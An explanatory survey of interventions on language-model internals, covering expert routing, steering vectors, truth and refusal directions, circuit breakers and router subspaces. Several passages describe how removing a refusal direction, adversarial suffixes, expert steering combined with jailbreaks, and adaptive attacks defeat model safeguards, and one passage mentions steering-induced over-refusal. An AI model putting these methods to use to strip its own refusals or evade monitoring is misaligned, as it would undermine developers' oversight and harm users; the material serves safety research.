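# Safety interventions on a language model's internal control pathways and on its represented content

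## Control pathways and represented content inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and often add a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions placed before the user's input. Researchers can also influence a model by intervening inside the network while it runs. Some interventions change how the model computes, including which parts process a token, where information flows, and when the computation stops. Others change only the information that passes through the network, for instance by strengthening the internal signal for a concept. Researchers have tried both as safety measures but have not yet settled which gives more reliable control or which is harder for an attacker to get around.

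A language model's weights are the numbers that training sets once, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

### One token through one layer

Today's language models are almost all transformers, stacks of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest as a running sum: every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. They call this sum the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it is

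$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(m)} + f^{(m)}\right)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, $a^{(m)}$ the output of layer $m$'s attention stage and $f^{(m)}$ the output of its feed-forward stage. After the last layer a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token.

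Because each layer only adds to the stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can pass different information along different directions. Information passed this way is called represented content, and it can include the topic of a request, the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of an instruction.

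The attention stage consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. For token $i$ it computes

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

leaving out a scaling constant and the mask that hides later tokens. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. So $A$, the attention pattern, says how much token $i$ draws on each earlier token $j$, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head takes from there and how it writes the result into the stream. Suppose a request mentions an explosive twenty words before its end. The pattern accounts for the last token's reading from that word at all. Whether the head then brings over the topic, the language or the grammatical number depends on the other two matrices.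 Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separable, and much of what follows leans on that. They worked out the framework on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward stage. The algebra of a single head holds in large models too, although it is much harder there to say what any given head is for.

The outputs of a layer's attention heads add together, so deleting one head removes one term from the sum and leaves the layer's other heads unchanged.

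The feed-forward network comes next and processes each token's vector separately. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, cite earlier evidence that, roughly, attention retrieves information from the input and the feed-forward network stores what the model learned in training.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

In an ordinary, "dense" model every token uses the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks side by side, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A small linear layer, the router, makes the selection. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, set out the standard calculation. With $E$ experts and a token vector $h$ entering the layer, the router's matrix $W_r$ gives every expert a score, and softmax turns the scores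 into probabilities:

$$z = W_r h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}}$$

The layer keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, rescales those probabilities so that they sum to one, and adds up the experts' outputs with these weights:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}, \qquad \text{Output} = \sum_{i \in T} \tilde p_i \, \mathrm{Expert}_i(h)$$

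If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2, their probabilities are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do not. If the third expert's score rose from 0 to just over 1, that expert would replace the second. A small change in the router's input can therefore lead to a different computation, at least when two scores are close together at the cut-off.

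Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8 experts per token in each layer, and GPT-OSS-120B uses 4 of 128. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of model designs, lists some routers that score experts with a sigmoid function and others that use softmax. It also lists many models with "shared" experts, which process every token whatever the router selects. Models use experts to increase total capacity while keeping the part that runs for any one token small. Raschka explains that splitting the feed-forward block achieves this because the block holds a large share of a layer's parameters.

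Mixtures of experts now dominate among large models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten models ranked highest by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, among those with disclosed architectures, all used the design. So does every model in Raschka's gallery that has more than 33 billion parameters and is dated between late April and late November 2026. One of them is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the models with downloadable weights in December 2026, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It sends each token through 16 of its 896 routed experts plus two shared ones, and so uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, or about 3.7%. That is near the low end of the range for the 75 sparse models compared in Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, which runs from about 3% to 21%.

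Smaller models vary more in design. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Google models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, some dense and some mixture-of-experts. A safety method that acts on routers can't be used on the dense models because they have none.

### Two ways of stopping early

A model can also answer before finishing its usual computation. The term "early exit" covers two different ways of doing this.

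A language model can stop its computation at an intermediate layer. All layers add to the same stream, so the vector at any depth $\ell$ has the right shape for the unembedding, and $W_U x^{(\ell)}$ gives a next-token prediction, though not necessarily a good one. Elhage and colleagues analyse the extreme case, a model with no layers. It can only reproduce which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack", because no information has moved between tokens. Stopping early loses whatever the skipped layers would have contributed, which may include the computation that turns a recognised harmful request into a refusal. A model's depth is not always the same as its number of distinct layers. Raschka's gallery describes a model, GLM-5.4, that runs its middle layers twice and gets 106 layer applications from 78 distinct layers.

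The other version of halting applies to written reasoning. Many current models, including Gemma 4 in its thinking mode, write a reasoning trace before they answer. Each token of the trace requires a full pass through the layers, and later tokens can attend to it, so the trace extends the computation over more tokens rather than more layers. Halting this reasoning means ending the trace before the model would end it and taking the answer from that point.

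### The two kinds of intervention

A control pathway is a part of the model that determines which computation runs, where information flows or when processing stops. An intervention on a control pathway changes one of these directly, by altering the set $T$ of selected experts, the attention pattern $A$, the exit layer $\ell$ or the length of the reasoning trace.

A content intervention changes the vector $x$ and then lets the model's own formulas run on the altered vector. The plainest form is content steering,

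$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction in activation space and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with a negative value weakening whatever $v$ stands for. A common way to obtain $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that have some property, average them again over prompts that lack it, and subtract. Researchers have found such a direction for refusal itself.

By contrast, Fayyaz and colleagues intervene on a router. They raise a chosen expert's score just above the highest score in its layer, so that the selection step has to include that expert. The token's vector enters the layer unchanged.

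| Intervention | What it changes directly | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert steering | Router scores, and through them the set of active experts | Control pathway |
| Editing an attention pattern | Where a head reads | Control pathway |
| Exit at a layer | How many layers run | Control pathway |
| Halting written reasoning | How many tokens precede the answer | Control pathway |
| Content steering | The residual stream along one direction | Content |
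| Swapping in the residual stream from a matched prompt | The residual stream as a whole | Content |
| Silencing an attention head | Where the head reads and what it writes | Both |

The intervention in the last row, silencing (or ablating) a head, is hard to interpret because it deletes the entire term $h_i$, including both the pattern $A$ and the product $W_O W_V$. If the model refuses less often afterwards, it may no longer attend to the harmful word. Or it may still be able to attend to the word through other heads, but have nothing that carries the word's meaning forward in the right form. Ablation alone shows that the head matters, but not which explanation is correct. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to hold one half of the head fixed and change the other, for example by keeping the pattern from the original run while altering the values it copies.

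Routers blur the line in another way, since a router reads content in order to choose. Its scores are a linear function of the token's vector, so content steering changes them too:

$$W_r(h + \alpha v) = z + \alpha W_r v$$

Unless $W_r v$ is zero, adding a concept vector $v$ also changes the router's scores and can change which experts run. It changes attention patterns too, because $A$ is computed from $x$. Ye and colleagues call the residual stream "both state and instruction", and they use the router's linearity to split the stream into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that does not. Forcing a different expert to run also changes the content from the next layer on, because that expert writes a different output. The table labels interventions by where they enter the model, but their effects may appear in either the control pathways or the content.

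Some methods deliberately combine control pathways and represented content. Marbut and colleagues compute a steering direction from a single expert's output, then apply it in proportion to the router's probability for that expert. The steering changes the represented content, and the router controls how strongly.

### Refusal as the test behaviour

Most experiments of this sort use the refusal of harmful requests as their test, partly because the safety of a chat model depends on whether it reliably refuses them. Refusal is also convenient to study. Researchers find a direction or an expert by contrasting sets of prompts, and it is easy to assemble harmful requests and harmless ones of similar form. The outcome also looks easy to score, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

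Marbut and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, label each answer as a refusal, a full response or a non-response. Non-responses were gibberish or text that neither refused nor addressed the request. Without that label, an intervention that just broke the model would count as a successful attack. Six human raters agreed with GPT-4o on 85% of labels in a sample of 750 answers. The test had 100 harmful requests, so a rate near one half has a sampling error of about five percentage points even before any judging mistakes, and small differences between two interventions mean little.

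Refusal is also a narrow target. A component that controls whether a model refuses to write a phishing email may have nothing to do with whether the model is honest or behaves well as an agent with tools.

### Four criteria for comparing interventions

An intervention's effect has to be measured against what the model does without it, which varies widely between models. With no system prompt and no intervention, GPT-OSS-20B answered 10% of the harmful requests in Marbut and colleagues' test, Mixtral 46%, and OLMoE, a small research model, 64%. Ratios of attack success rates can mislead when the baseline is high. Steering a whole layer of Mixtral brought the attack success rate to 92%, and applying a single expert's direction at the same layer achieved 49% of that figure. That is a rate of about 45%, so the single expert did not raise the rate above Mixtral's 46% baseline. Figures reported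 as "up to" some amount need similar care. Fayyaz and colleagues report that expert steering raised safe responses by up to 20%, which is the best case across several models and datasets.

Side effects are the price. The obvious one is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests; a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero and is useless. Fayyaz and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal when they steered towards safety. In a separate experiment, where they steered models to stick to a supplied document, they also ran an ordinary reading-comprehension test as a control, and the scores barely moved: 95% before and after for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 84% and 83% for OLMoE. A more sensitive check compares the model's next-token probabilities before the intervention, $Q$, with those after it, $Q'$, through the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

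$$\mathrm{KL}(Q, Q') = \sum_t Q(t)\,\log\frac{Q(t)}{Q'(t)}$$

This is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part. On harmless text it should stay small.

An intervention that researchers tune on one set of prompts may fail on other topics, in other languages or even just under a different system prompt. On GPT-OSS-20B with no system prompt, whole-layer steering produced an attack success rate of 94%, and steering with one expert's direction at the same location produced about 65%. When Marbut and colleagues added a longer system prompt with safety guidelines, whole-layer steering still reached 83%, but the single expert's direction fell to about 13%. Both methods were content interventions in the same layer of the same model, so the kind of intervention is not enough to predict whether it will work under new conditions.

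Another test of a defence is whether it resists an adaptive adversary, meaning an attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it. A fixed list of old jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) is a much easier test, because nobody wrote them with the new defence in mind. The attacker's access also matters. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model has to get round an internal defence from outside, while someone who has downloaded the weights can inspect the defence, work against it directly or switch it off. Downloadable models are not far behind the frontier. By Raschka's calculation, the best one trailed the best publicly available closed models by 93 days on December 3, 2026. Attackers can also combine methods, so testing each one separately may understate the danger. When Fayyaz and colleagues steered experts in the unsafe direction, safe responses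 fell by 41%. When they combined this steering with existing jailbreak prompts, GPT-OSS-120B went from fully safe to fully unsafe on their test.

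## Interventions on concepts and truth directions

The usual recipe for a steering direction subtracts the average activation over prompts without some property from the average over prompts with it. All the activations come from the same layer and token position:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the recorded vector for prompt $x$, $D^+$ holds the prompts with the property and $D^-$ the prompts without it. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat r$. An experimenter can then add a multiple of $r$ to the activations or project the direction out. Projection subtracts whatever part of the vector lies along $\hat r$:

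$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$$

Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions. Two true statements produce (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two false ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is $r$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto $\hat r$ is 6.4 for the true average and 1.4 for the false average.

Suppose a new false statement is represented at (2, 1), so its component along $\hat r$ is 2.0. Adding $r$ once moves it to (5, 5) and raises that component to 7.0, well within the range of true statements. Projecting the direction out instead moves it to (0.8, −0.6), where the component is zero.

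Projection would also send both averages to the same point, (0.16, −0.12). This removes the average difference between true and false statements, but individual statements still differ in the remaining dimension, and whatever the model encodes there is preserved. Addition can change other concepts, because it also moved the statement three units along the horizontal axis. If the model used that axis for something else, such as how formal the text is, the formality signal moved too. Only concepts at a right angle to $r$ are unaffected.

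The recipe has lasted. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), from November 2026, still uses these formulas on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Truth directions

Much of the early work was about truth. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained probes (simple linear classifiers) on the outputs of single attention heads in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The most accurate probe was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, so the model seemed to carry information that it was not using.

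The intervention adds a multiple of the truth direction to the outputs of the 48 attention heads with the highest probe accuracy, at every token the model generates. Because this happens after a head has computed its attention pattern, it changes the head's output but not which tokens that head attends to. It is therefore a content intervention, even though it targets specific heads.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative. LLaMA-7B did give that reply more often as the steering got stronger, and its combined score rose and then fell.

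Steering helped LLaMA-7B less than simply putting worked examples in the prompt. With about 5% of the questions available for tuning, steering raised the model's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, worked examples raised it to 49.5%, and the two together raised it to 51.4%. Without retuning, steering also raised accuracy on other question sets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

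Li and colleagues also compared steering directions. The difference of means scored 42.3%, the probe's direction 34.8% and a random direction 31.2%. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the probe's direction does worse than the difference of means. Logistic regression, the standard probe, finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. If a second feature overlaps with truth, the boundary tilts, which reduces interference from that feature. The tilt helps the probe separate true statements from false ones, but it also turns the steering vector away from the truth direction.

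They then tested how much each kind of direction changes a model's behavior. They extracted directions from sentences such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence it gives to true statements. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. The difference of means had a larger effect in seven of their eight conditions.

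In the same experiments, Marks and Tegmark built another direction from text unrelated to facts, contrasting likely final words with unlikely ones. Its probe classified truth poorly, yet adding the direction still scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A vector can therefore steer an answer from false to true without representing truth, so steering alone doesn't justify calling it a truth direction. Truth also didn't always lie along one line. In a middle layer of that model, the axis separating true from false statements about cities was nearly at a right angle to the axis for the negated versions of those statements. All the curated statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the results can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

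*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible explanation for why a model trained to predict text would develop a linear truth direction, based on reproducing one in a single-layer toy transformer. In the training data, true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements along a line.

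### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made content steering a safety topic with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared how 13 dense open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, processed harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, they found one direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

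Removing the direction changed little else. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by at most 1.4 points. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. So, at least in these models, someone with the weights could remove refusal and leave the model's other abilities mostly intact.

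In some models, the refusal direction was not the only safeguard. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% of harmful test requests without a system prompt, but 22.6% with its default one. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made almost no difference. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and note that the vector might represent harm or danger.

Later work kept the practical result but dropped the idea that refusal is a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of up to five dimensions in which every vector controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities, and of questions too vague to answer. Most pairs of these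 directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Adding any of these directions had much the same effect. On a balanced test where unmodified Gemma-2-9B was right half the time by construction, steering made it refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, so accuracy stayed at about one half. These results come from steering strengths near the top of the range. Weaker steering produced fewer refusals of both kinds, but the two rates rose together along every direction. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. One made it stress that it was not human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

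By contrast, removing the direction for any one category in Gemma overturned between 0% and 14% of the refusals in a mixed pool, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together overturned 81%. This is consistent with the categories sharing a core component while also having separate ones. Arditi and colleagues had drawn their harmful prompts from four datasets, which may be why a single direction worked so well for them.

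### Can an attacker hide the content?

The best argument for defending at the level of content is that a model must represent a request in order to act on it. An attacker can translate a dangerous question, bury it in a story or surround it with nonsense, but the model cannot answer it usefully unless information about its meaning reaches the layers that produce the answer. A defense that targets a particular expert or attention head lacks this advantage, because other components may be able to do the same job.

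*Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the end of the user's instruction and the second at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A defence that reads the harmfulness direction could therefore catch requests that the model's own refusal mechanism misses.

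Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix (a string optimised to prevent refusal) on Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced the signal along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless prompts. The attention heads that normally produce that signal attended to the suffix instead of the instruction. The suffix suppressed the represented content by changing where information flowed, so a defence based on the refusal direction also depends on a control pathway.

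The argument therefore needs to be narrower. A model must represent the content of a request to answer it, but it doesn't have to represent the request as *harmful*, and certainly not at the one token and layer that a defence checks. For example, the model might represent detailed instructions for a dangerous task as a chemistry question or a piece of fiction.

### Training that disrupts harmful representations

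Circuit breakers, introduced by Zou and colleagues in 2024, build on the stronger half of this argument. The method retrains the model instead of adding a vector at run time. Joad and colleagues summarise it as rerouting harmful representations into orthogonal subspaces. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful text to be orthogonal to their original values. Later layers then no longer receive the request in the form they learned to use, so the model should fail to produce a coherent harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse.

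A second part of the training keeps activations on harmless text close to their old values so that the model stays useful. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty for any change on a control set of neutral examples.

Circuit breakers are in principle harder to get around than a refusal direction, because an attacker who suppresses the refusal still doesn't get a working answer. But the training covers only the harmful text in its dataset, and an adaptive adversary can search for inputs that convey the same meaning through representations the training didn't change. Attackers who optimised specifically against circuit breakers later got past them.

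### What steering against over-refusal costs

Most developers who use content steering have a more modest goal, such as stopping a model from refusing innocent questions. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied what else changes in this case. They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour is preserved, in this case the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also persists under altered conditions, such as when a jailbreak prompt precedes the request.

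They tried five ways of computing a direction on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the plain difference of means, the results were:

| Model | Answers harmless look-alikes | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
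| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The look-alikes are requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The third column shows that every method made the model less safe under jailbreaks to some degree. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five methods reduced safety under jailbreaks by 19 to 30 percentage points, or 35% to 55% of its original level. Someone who checked only the first two columns would probably miss this and ship the model.

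Building the protection into the steering direction did not reliably prevent losses. One of the five methods computes one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, then removes part of their overlap before steering. It still lost 25 points on Llama-3.1-8B. For the other methods, Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests with refusals to the training examples and found no consistent benefit. The difference-of-means method lost 28 points with or without them.

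In a two-dimensional projection of activations from one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix moved markedly towards the harmless ones. This suggests an explanation, since a vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. The projection covers only the last token, so it doesn't contradict the finding that harmfulness is still represented elsewhere, but it does show that this steering vector can't use that information.

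Steering can also change behavior other than refusal. Goyal and Daumé steered Llama-3.1-8B to answer from a supplied document rather than from memory, and its accuracy on questions that required this rose from 35% to between 52% and 57%. Its accuracy stayed near 49% without a document, but fell from 46% to between 21% and 25% when the document was irrelevant.

Their experiments push models towards answering, so they provide little evidence of how well steering towards refusal would resist an attack. Joad and colleagues study steering towards refusal, where the drawback is over-refusal. The jailbreaks also came from an existing collection of 25 prompts, which were applied to 100 requests, and an adaptive adversary would presumably do better.

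### Spillover from one behaviour to another

In the two-dimensional example, adding a truth direction also moved anything that shared the horizontal axis. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured this side effect in real models. They wrote prompts in five categories that a model might refuse: harmful acts, copyright, sexual content, deception and breaches of platform policy. For each category, they found a plane (two directions instead of one) that captured most of the variation between prompts set up for refusing and those set up for complying. Then they projected out one category's plane and recorded how the model's preference between the labels REFUSE and COMPLY changed in all five categories.

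In Llama-3-8B, removing a category's plane shifted that category's preference, measured as a difference of log-probabilities, by 4.06 on average, which changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 58. It also shifted the other categories' preferences by 3.71, a factor of about 41. The pattern was the same in Gemma-2-9B (5.03 for the category itself and 4.73 for the others) and Mistral-7B (3.11 and 2.99). Removing random planes of the same size had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, so general damage from deleting two dimensions does not fully explain the effect on other categories.

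A narrower intervention spills less but also does less. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B:

| Directions removed per category | Effect on its own category | Average effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

With three directions, removing a category affected the others more than itself.

The spillover is also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deception strongly affected sexual content and harmful acts, but removing the plane for either of those had little effect on deception. Geometric overlap between two planes explains only part of this. Sharma and colleagues found the largest effects where the planes overlapped and the removed plane also lay close to the directions that carry the model's overall decision to refuse or comply. In larger models, the link between overlap and effect was weak, with a correlation of about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B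 and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, and Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

These numbers probably overstate how tangled the categories are. All five are kinds of refusal, and the planes that Sharma and colleagues removed still contained the shared signal for refusing or complying, so the test was bound to show some spillover. When they separated what two planes shared from what was unique to each, removing a unique part often had a more specific effect. They also scored a choice between two labels, not the answers a user would see. The spillover is still relevant to developers, because computing a direction for one kind of refusal in the ordinary way also captures the shared signal.

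### One strength for every input

Plain addition moves every input by the same amount, although inputs start at different positions. In the small example, a false statement at 1.4 along $\hat r$ must move five units to reach the average true one at 6.4. The same push would send a statement already at 6.4 to 11.4, further out than anything the model produced in the original data. A strength that suits the average prompt will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is steered towards the word "pear" at a fixed strength and brings up pears whatever the prompt is about.

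Their remedy is a gate that sets the strength separately for each token. If $T(h)$ is the steered vector, the model uses

$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h), \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^{\top} h + b)}}$$

The gate $g$ is a small classifier, trained at each layer to tell examples of the unwanted behaviour from neutral ones. When $g$ is near 0, the token is left unchanged, and when it is near 1, the intervention applies in full. With the gate, pears appear only when the prompt is about fruit. In tests on toxic language, adding the gate to steering methods improved their trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping the model useful. The gated versions also did better than three earlier methods that adapt steering to the input.

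Gating reduces the over-refusal problem, since a harmless prompt should mostly pass through unchanged. It helps less with security because the gate is itself a linear readout of the residual stream, so a jailbreak that moves a harmful request towards the harmless region would lower $g$ just when steering is needed. The design also combines the two kinds of intervention, since the vector it adds is content, while the gate functions as a control pathway that determines whether steering happens at all.

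## Separating routing signals from content in a router's mathematics

The router of a mixture-of-experts model, like that gate, is a linear readout of the residual stream, so it is one of the few parts of a language model that can be analyzed exactly. Its weights alone determine which changes to a token's vector could alter the choice of experts and which could not. Ye and colleagues published this split in April 2026. It makes the distinction between control pathways and represented content precise, but only within a single layer.

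### What a router can read

The router scores each of the $E$ experts by taking the dot product of the token's vector $h$ with that expert's row in the router's matrix $W_r$. Any part of $h$ perpendicular to all the rows adds zero to every score, so the scores depend only on the part of $h$ in the row space, the set of all weighted sums of the rows.

The rows usually overlap, so Ye and colleagues use singular value decomposition to find perpendicular axes for the same space. It factors the matrix as $W_r = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where the columns of $V$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Keeping only the columns with non-zero singular values gives axes that span the row space exactly. Projecting $h$ onto them yields the visible part, and the remainder is the blind part:

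$$h_{\text{vis}} = V V^{\top} h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - h_{\text{vis}}, \qquad W_r\, h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The last equation holds for every possible input, and nobody has to train or tune anything to get it.

The visible part has at most one dimension per expert, so it is small. In the six models that Ye and colleagues analysed, it takes up between about 1% of the dimensions (32 of 2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B) and 6% (128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B).

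### A router with two experts

Take a router with the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) that selects one expert per token. For the hidden state (2, 1, 5), the visible part is (2, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). The scores are 2 and 1, so the first expert runs.

| Change to the hidden state | New state | Scores | Expert that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 5) | 2 and 1 | First |
| Raise the third number to 50 | (2, 1, 50) | 2 and 1 | First |
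| Add 2 to the second number | (2, 3, 5) | 2 and 3 | Second |
| Add the concept direction (0, 1, 1) twice | (2, 3, 7) | 2 and 3 | Second |
| Add only the blind part of that direction, twice | (2, 1, 7) | 2 and 1 | First |
| Add 1 to the first and second numbers | (3, 2, 5) | 3 and 2 | First |

The concept direction has a visible part, (0, 1, 0), which switches the expert, and a blind part, (0, 0, 1), which does not. Real steering directions will almost always have both parts. Even a random direction would have about 6% of its squared length in Qwen3's visible part.

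The last row of the table shows that the visible part is slightly too large, because raising all the scores equally never changes which expert is selected. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) removes this common shift by subtracting the router matrix's average row from every row, which leaves at most $E - 1$ dimensions. The paper also proves that the set of selected experts stays the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. In the example the gap is 1, so changes below 0.5 do not affect the selection. The gap differs from token to token, so the same steering vector can change the selected experts at some tokens and not at others.

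In real models, the router reads the hidden state after a normalisation step that rescales it to a standard size, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) write in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. Raising the third number to 50 before that step would shrink the other two. The first expert would still win, but by a smaller margin, and in a model that mixes several experts the weights would become more equal. Some models also add a separate bias to each expert's score to balance the load, a method that Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) describe in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. A bias could then outweigh the shrunken scores and change which experts are selected. The guarantee applies to the vector the router receives, so an edit made before normalisation has to account for the rescaling.

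### How the routing signal changes between layers

To see what each part contains, Ye and colleagues trained probes on about two million tokens to predict which expert would score highest, either in the same layer or in the next one. Approximate accuracies across the six models were:

| Probe reads | Expert in this layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

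The 99% is mainly a check that the method works. The 67% is more informative because the blind part cannot affect this layer's choice and only contains information that correlates with the visible part. A safety monitor built on a probe can have the same problem, predicting a decision well from information that plays no role in it.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the visible part contains almost no information about the next layer's choice. That seems too strong, since probes on a random 2% of the dimensions were right only 1% to 6% of the time, far below the visible part's 35%. The blind part also gives a probe at least 15 times as many dimensions to use. Labzin and colleagues made a fairer comparison on four models, between the router's subspace and an equally large one that captured the stream's main variation. The main-variation subspace was much easier to predict from one layer to the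 next, but it recovered only 41% to 80% of the selected experts, while the router's subspace recovered about 99% or more. So the information that sets routing does differ from the information that persists across layers.

The blind part is stable across layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 between most neighbours, while the visible part changes substantially. Ye and colleagues call this "rotation". In their account, each layer's experts turn content that their own router could not read into the signal that the next router reads.

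Labzin and colleagues found that part of the apparent change between layers comes from measuring a similar signal in different coordinates, because each router has its own axes. After they rotated every layer's visible part into a common frame, a single linear rule for moving from one layer to the next kept 79% to 90% of the predictive power of rules fitted separately to each layer. A shared rule predicted very little in the original coordinates. The routing signal therefore develops in a fairly regular way, but the routers are not interchangeable, and sharing their weights across layers badly damaged the models.

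### Why paths are easier to interpret than experts

A single routing choice separates tokens only coarsely. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer, and every token in every language has one of them as its top choice, so each expert handles many unrelated things. Across nine consecutive layers, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible sequences of top choices. If each layer sorts tokens by a different criterion, the sequence can identify something much more specific than any one choice can.

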